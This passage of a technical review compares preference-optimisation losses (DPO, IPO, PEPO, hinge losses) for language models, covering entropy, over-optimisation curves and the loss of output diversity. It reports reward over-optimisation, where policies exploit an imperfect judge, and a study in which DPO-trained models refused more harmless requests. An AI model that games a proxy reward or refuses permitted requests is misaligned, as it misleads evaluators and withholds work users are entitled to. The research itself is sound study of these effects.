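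Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that, like χPO's, depends on the coverage of a single good policy, and they do so without knowing who wrote the data. It applies only to the tabular case, where each prompt and response has its own parameter. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text. The theory also requires far more ensemble members than anyone trains. Even with one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives L = 19, while the experiments used two or three. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is extending the guarantee to general models.

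On UltraFeedback, DPO got worse after the first few epochs, but PEPO didn't. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wasn't the best one. The win rates below compare each method at its best epoch with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so chance alone would not easily produce PEPO's lead. These win rates do not isolate the effect of pessimism, because combining several models often helps however they are combined. With the two 7-billion-parameter models, adding still more members (raising L) lowered the win rate, since each member then had less data.

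PEPO takes more compute to run because every member of the ensemble has to score the text. It also produces no single set of weights, so developers can use it only as the last stage of training.

### Weighting entropy directly

A developer who mainly wants varied output can act on entropy itself. The KL penalty already contains it:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −H(π) − E[ log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π,

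where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Multiplying H(π) by a weight α changes the optimal policy to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/α) · exp( r(x, y)/(αβ) ).

The loss then multiplies the policy's log-odds for the chosen response by α but leaves the reference's log-odds unchanged. With α = 2 and β = 0.1, an 80% preference multiplies the odds between two equally likely responses by about 1,000 instead of a million. A larger α also flattens the reference distribution. With α = 2, a string that is 10²⁰ times less likely than a good answer under the reference would be only 10¹⁰ times less likely before rewards are applied, so a high α makes poor text more probable along with good alternatives. Values of α below 1 sharpen the policy. When preferences on a pair are unanimous, the optimal margin is infinite for any positive α, as it is for DPO.

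The weight can also differ between responses. If the only regulariser is an entropy bonus, weighted by 1/|y| for a response of |y| tokens, the loss compares average log-probabilities per token, much as SimPO does, and no longer includes the reference model.

All of these changes still act only through the stored pairs. Soft preference optimisation (SPO) instead adds a separate KL term to the preference loss. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this term covers the model's entire output distribution and so prevents unwanted shifts outside the dataset. Like the penalty on fresh samples that Song and colleagues use, it constrains unseen responses, which no choice of f can do.

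## What tests on language models show about concentration and over-optimisation

Both DPO and IPO can over-optimise a language model, and preference training often makes its answers more alike. There is much less evidence that ordinary training leaves nearly all the probability on a single response, partly because few experiments measure this directly. Azar and colleagues obtained such greedy policies by training three logits almost to their limit, but a language model can produce far more responses, and developers stop training it much earlier.

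### Measuring concentration

The most direct measure is the probability of the policy's most likely response, which is close to 1 for a greedy policy. Long responses rarely have a probability that high. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. At 0.99 per token, it is about 0.37, and at 0.999, about 0.9. The rise of 5.85 nats that Mouiche and Bahi measured on Pythia-410M makes the most likely output about 350 times as probable, but its probability could still be tiny. Researchers can't search every possible text, so they usually use the output of greedy decoding, which may not be the most likely response.

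Token entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the next token. For tokens with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Summing token entropy along each response sampled from the policy, then averaging over responses, gives the entropy of the whole response distribution. Token entropy measured on stored responses describes contexts that the trained policy may no longer reach. Entropy also treats different wordings of the same point as different outcomes. For example, the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ different 100-token texts allowed by one bit of entropy per token could all make the same point.

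Some researchers compute entropy over only the ten most likely tokens. If they rescale those ten probabilities to sum to one, the entropy does not reflect any probability that moves to the rest of the vocabulary. For example, ten equally likely tokens have the same entropy whether they hold 99% or 50% of the total probability. Researchers can track this shift with the top-10 mass, which is the combined probability of the ten tokens before rescaling.

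Researchers can also sample several answers to a prompt and compare them. They count distinct word sequences, measure distances between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), or use a classifier to check whether the answers contradict each other. Small samples can miss rare answers, and a response with a 5% probability is absent from 44% of sets of 16. The sampling temperature also affects the measured diversity, because values below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 4 to 1 between two tokens become 10 to 1.

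KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, not how concentrated it is. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that gave one response 99% of the probability had a KL divergence of only 0.86. For long text, however, a low KL can rule out a greedy policy. If no response has a reference probability above 10⁻²⁰, a policy that puts 90% of its probability on one response must have a KL divergence of at least 41, so a measured value of 20 would rule out such a policy. A value of 60 would not prove that the policy is greedy, because it could have moved to a broad range of unusual responses.

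### Likelihood and output quality

Shi and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on two models that could already follow instructions, a closed 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R. They trained on two datasets, 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs covering several languages, code, safety and tool use. They tried six values of each loss's main setting. Training lasted at most one epoch, about 1,960 updates on UltraFeedback, but the peak learning rate was ten or twenty times the one used for Zephyr.

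The hinge loss in the experiment, like the original SLiC-HF loss, leaves the reference model out of the comparison between chosen and rejected responses, but it adds a term that encourages the chosen response to stay more likely than under the reference model. It also averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the DPO and IPO losses sum them.

To measure quality, Shi and colleagues sampled answers to 433 prompts and compared them with answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A closed reward model scored both, and a sigmoid turned the difference in scores into a win probability. The win probability therefore depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which answer scored higher.

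Making the chosen response more likely, or widening the likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses, did not reliably raise the win probability. The best policies gave both responses moderate likelihoods. Under DPO and IPO, policies trained with settings that produced very large gaps often got worse after 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the data. At both model sizes, a quadratic fit of win probability against the chosen response's likelihood had about 25% less error than a straight line. An improvement this large suggests that the relationship is curved, although a quadratic always fits the same points at least as well as a line because it has an extra parameter.

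Answer length is not an obvious explanation. Its correlation with the chosen response's likelihood was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, and neither was statistically significant. This test covers only linear relationships with likelihood, so length could still affect the reward model's scores.

Shi and colleagues also added a likelihood term to DPO, with four weights at each of three values of β. The term hardly affected the win probability when it hardly changed the chosen response's likelihood, but when it raised that likelihood, it could take the policy past the point where the win probability was highest. Policies that gave the chosen responses more probability were better at factual recall, as measured on two sets of trivia questions, but used a narrower range of word sequences across prompts.

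The researchers identify two warning signs of decline, which are falling entropy over the ten likeliest tokens and a fall in those tokens' total probability. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy rose at first and later fell, often starting to fall when win probability peaked. They think training first brings the probabilities of the chosen responses' tokens closer to those of the alternatives, then pushes them so low that a few other tokens dominate. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but probability shifted to tokens outside the top ten, which can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer.

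IPO's finite target evidently did not prevent the later fall in entropy. But entropy had risen first, so the policy may still have been far from greedy, and the number of distinct word sequences across prompts kept growing after entropy began to fall. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring entropy to decide when to stop training or how much weight to give a likelihood term. They warn against forcing every task to the same entropy, since a request for a random number needs a broad distribution.

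### Over-optimisation curves

Research on over-optimisation began with explicit reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second on its labels. They then optimised against this imperfect copy and found that optimising too far could lower the score given by the first model.

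DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at seven values of β, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own on 256 held-out prompts.

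As KL divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell. At low β, many runs peaked after a quarter of the data and declined over the rest of the epoch. One epoch can therefore be too long, and comparing final checkpoints may miss each method's best policy. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so the overall shape of the curves is more reliable than small differences along them.

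To describe the curves, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues borrowed a formula from Gao and colleagues:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here R is the win rate, used in place of the true reward, and a and b are fitted constants. For positive b, the formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall more clearly than they support this particular formula.

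IPO over-optimised less than DPO or the hinge loss and ended with a lower KL divergence from the reference model at the same β. Its performance declined little or not at all with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model performed worst under all three losses, moving far from the reference and declining almost at once.

The advantage at equal β is weak evidence for IPO, because the same β does not regularise the two losses equally. IPO should have a lower KL even with the larger target of 1/β that the paper uses for it. The largest IPO model may also have shown no decline because no run moved it far enough from the reference model.

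Other training statistics were also poor predictors of quality. For DPO and the hinge loss, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and positive, but this was entirely because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful as a predictor.

The chosen reward on held-out pairs followed a curve much like that of the KL divergence. Win rates improved as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell once this displacement grew too large. This agrees with the results of Shi and colleagues, who used different models, different data and a different judge.

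Length explains only part of the over-optimisation. Small models, and models held close to the reference, relied more on length as a shortcut when assigning implicit rewards. Adding a length penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but did not remove the decline in win rate.

### Comparing losses after tuning β

A fairer comparison gives each loss its own β, or compares policies at the same KL. Tang and colleagues did this in a controlled summarisation experiment. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human data, used it to relabel every pair and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with each of their six losses, over a wide range of β and at two learning rates. They compared each policy head-to-head with one trained with online IPO against the same preference model.

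With every loss, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The losses peaked at similar win rates and similar KL values, but at different values of β. Under DPO, β = 0.01 led to a large KL and poor summaries, while β = 100 kept the policy too close to the reference to improve much. The best results came at a β of about 1.

The curves for neighbouring values of β joined almost without gaps. A developer could therefore reach roughly the same KL and win rate with either a lower β and a shorter run or a higher β and a longer one. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of a squared loss at equal β comes from stronger regularisation, which DPO can match by adjusting its settings.

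The test covers one task and small policies. Its 256 evaluation prompts came from the training set, so it could miss differences in how well the losses generalise. Policies with the same KL and win rate may still differ in variety, because neither measure determines how probability is spread among good answers.

Tang and colleagues also compared the losses using the original human labels, with PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries from each policy. Nearly all the losses now did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and their win rates were again close. The squared loss had needed a clearly different β from DPO in the controlled experiment, but it did not here. The best β evidently depends on the training set-up and the judge as well as the loss.

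Later comparisons do not always tune the losses this carefully. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained several open models to refuse dangerous requests, using the default settings from each method's original paper. On average, DPO made the models much safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. IPO largely avoided both problems but improved safety only slightly. IPO may simply have changed the models less. Comparing the two methods at equal safety could test this.

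They also varied β for DPO on Llama 3.1. At β = 0.01, answer quality collapsed, so the measured rate of harmful compliance was no longer a useful measure of safety, because a model that cannot write coherent text cannot help an attacker either. Cherednichenko and Klypa found no predictable relationship between β and the distance from the reference, whereas Tang and colleagues found that KL generally fell as β rose. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so neither result is enough to predict how DPO's β behaves elsewhere.

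### Variety among sampled answers

In the newest study, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. They measured variety as one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so identical summaries score zero. The win rates below compare the models' summaries with human ones.

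| Training | Variety in meaning | Win rate on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 60% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.32 | 61% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.24 | 90% |

DPO roughly halved the variety that remained after SFT. ORPO preserved more, but it improved the win rate by only about one point. Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison of divergences had the same problem, because the most varied policies had learned least from the preferences. A loss that preserves variety is more useful if it also matches the win rate of other losses.

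The training data had an even larger effect. In another condition, Karouzos and colleagues trained the model to summarise news articles, with a larger model's summaries as the chosen responses and the dataset's original summaries as the rejected ones. Variety fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 under the offline preference losses. Online reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same data kept it at 0.22 to 0.25.

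As part of the collapse, about 10% of the summaries followed a fixed template that began with what the article discusses, moved on to what the author argues or advises, and ended with what the article recommends. The larger model used this template at almost the same rate, while only about 0.2% of human summaries did. The trained models still had high win rates with the automated judge because each summary was fluent and the judging did not account for how alike they were.

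SFT can remove variety before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The Think models learn to reason before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, and ignored any reasoning text. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety in meaning.

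| Model family | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small effect of DPO on the Think models to SFT having already removed most of their variety. That explains only part of the difference, because DPO removed a smaller share of the remaining variety in the Think model (about 11%) than in the Instruct model (37%). The two families also used different preference pairs, and the Instruct family started from the Think model after SFT, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of its data and starting point.

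By another measure, the final models gave the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers in 16 samples, compared with 3.4 for the base model. On GSM8K, the figure was 1.3. This is close to a greedy policy in meaning, though not necessarily in wording. On creative writing, variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Think family, while a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because a base model gives many different wrong answers and training removes them. Comparing only correct answers left 83% of the fall in variety on IFEval, but 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On some mathematics and coding tasks, DPO increased variety slightly.

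At its exact optimum, DPO does not restore variety that SFT has removed. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, under DPO in multi-step tasks, two equally good responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If SFT leaves one 19 times as likely as the other, the optimal policy preserves that imbalance at any β. The same follows for IPO if the two responses have equal win rates, because its optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

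Forcing annotators to choose between equally good answers can make the imbalance worse, because a single label then creates a preference where none exists. IPO's finite margin limits this effect but does not remove it. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes variants of DPO that address this cause of lost variety. Some let annotators record a tie, and others deliberately select varied responses as winners.

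Neither study by Karouzos and colleagues tests IPO, so they cannot show whether IPO preserves more variety than DPO at the same quality. They show that variety falls substantially in realistic training, and that much of this loss can come from the data or an earlier training stage.

### Spreading and concentration

In some experiments, probability moves towards unlikely tokens or malformed text, while in others it gathers on a few outputs. Both can happen in the same policy, because probability can leave the responses in the preference dataset and still concentrate elsewhere.

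In a small experiment, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time, which gives 27 possible sequences. SFT used three of the sequences, and preference training used a single comparison between two of those three. Under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, the two compared sequences could lose much of their probability, and most of the lost probability went to a few sequences outside the comparison. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated runs differed considerably, so the loss function did not determine which sequences gained probability.

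The outputs that gain probability in a language model may be unusable. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. DPO at low β could make the models answer in the wrong format. The rejected responses could include malformed outputs, but a fixed dataset could not cover every new error the policy might develop. An online method that penalised each invalid answer kept the correct format in every test output, even without a KL penalty.

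This drift into invalid text is weak evidence about entropy. The share of valid outputs doesn't distinguish a highly concentrated model that always makes the same formatting mistake from a less concentrated one that makes many different mistakes.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, entropy rose early in training and fell later under DPO and IPO. Ren's squeezing effect may explain the later fall, because it should begin only once training has made the rejected responses unlikely, but the experiments did not isolate this cause. Because entropy can change direction during training, two studies that measured it at different points could report opposite trends for the same loss.

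The number of epochs, or passes through the data, can matter for the same reason. Shi and colleagues trained for at most one epoch, as did Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. In Pipano and colleagues' comparison of DPO with SquaredPO, DPO declined sharply only when trained for more than one epoch. But how far the policy moves in an epoch depends on the learning rate, batch size and β.

Differences in sampling also make the results harder to compare. Shi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and only from the most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability. This hides most of the tail of the distribution, although their top-10 mass still shows the tail's growth. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the summaries and 0.6 for Olmo 3, so their absolute figures for variety are not directly comparable.

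The hinge loss is the hardest case to explain. In Shi and colleagues' version, training widens the gap between the two responses in each pair until the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 1 nat higher than the rejected response's. For two responses of 200 tokens, this is a total gap of 200 nats, enough to make most rejected responses extremely unlikely. The squeezing effect would then favour concentration, but top-10 entropy kept rising and probability spread beyond the ten most likely tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that the hinge loss's different regularisation may be responsible. However, their hinge loss also differs from DPO and IPO in that it averages over tokens and does not compare against a reference model, and the experiments do not separate these effects.
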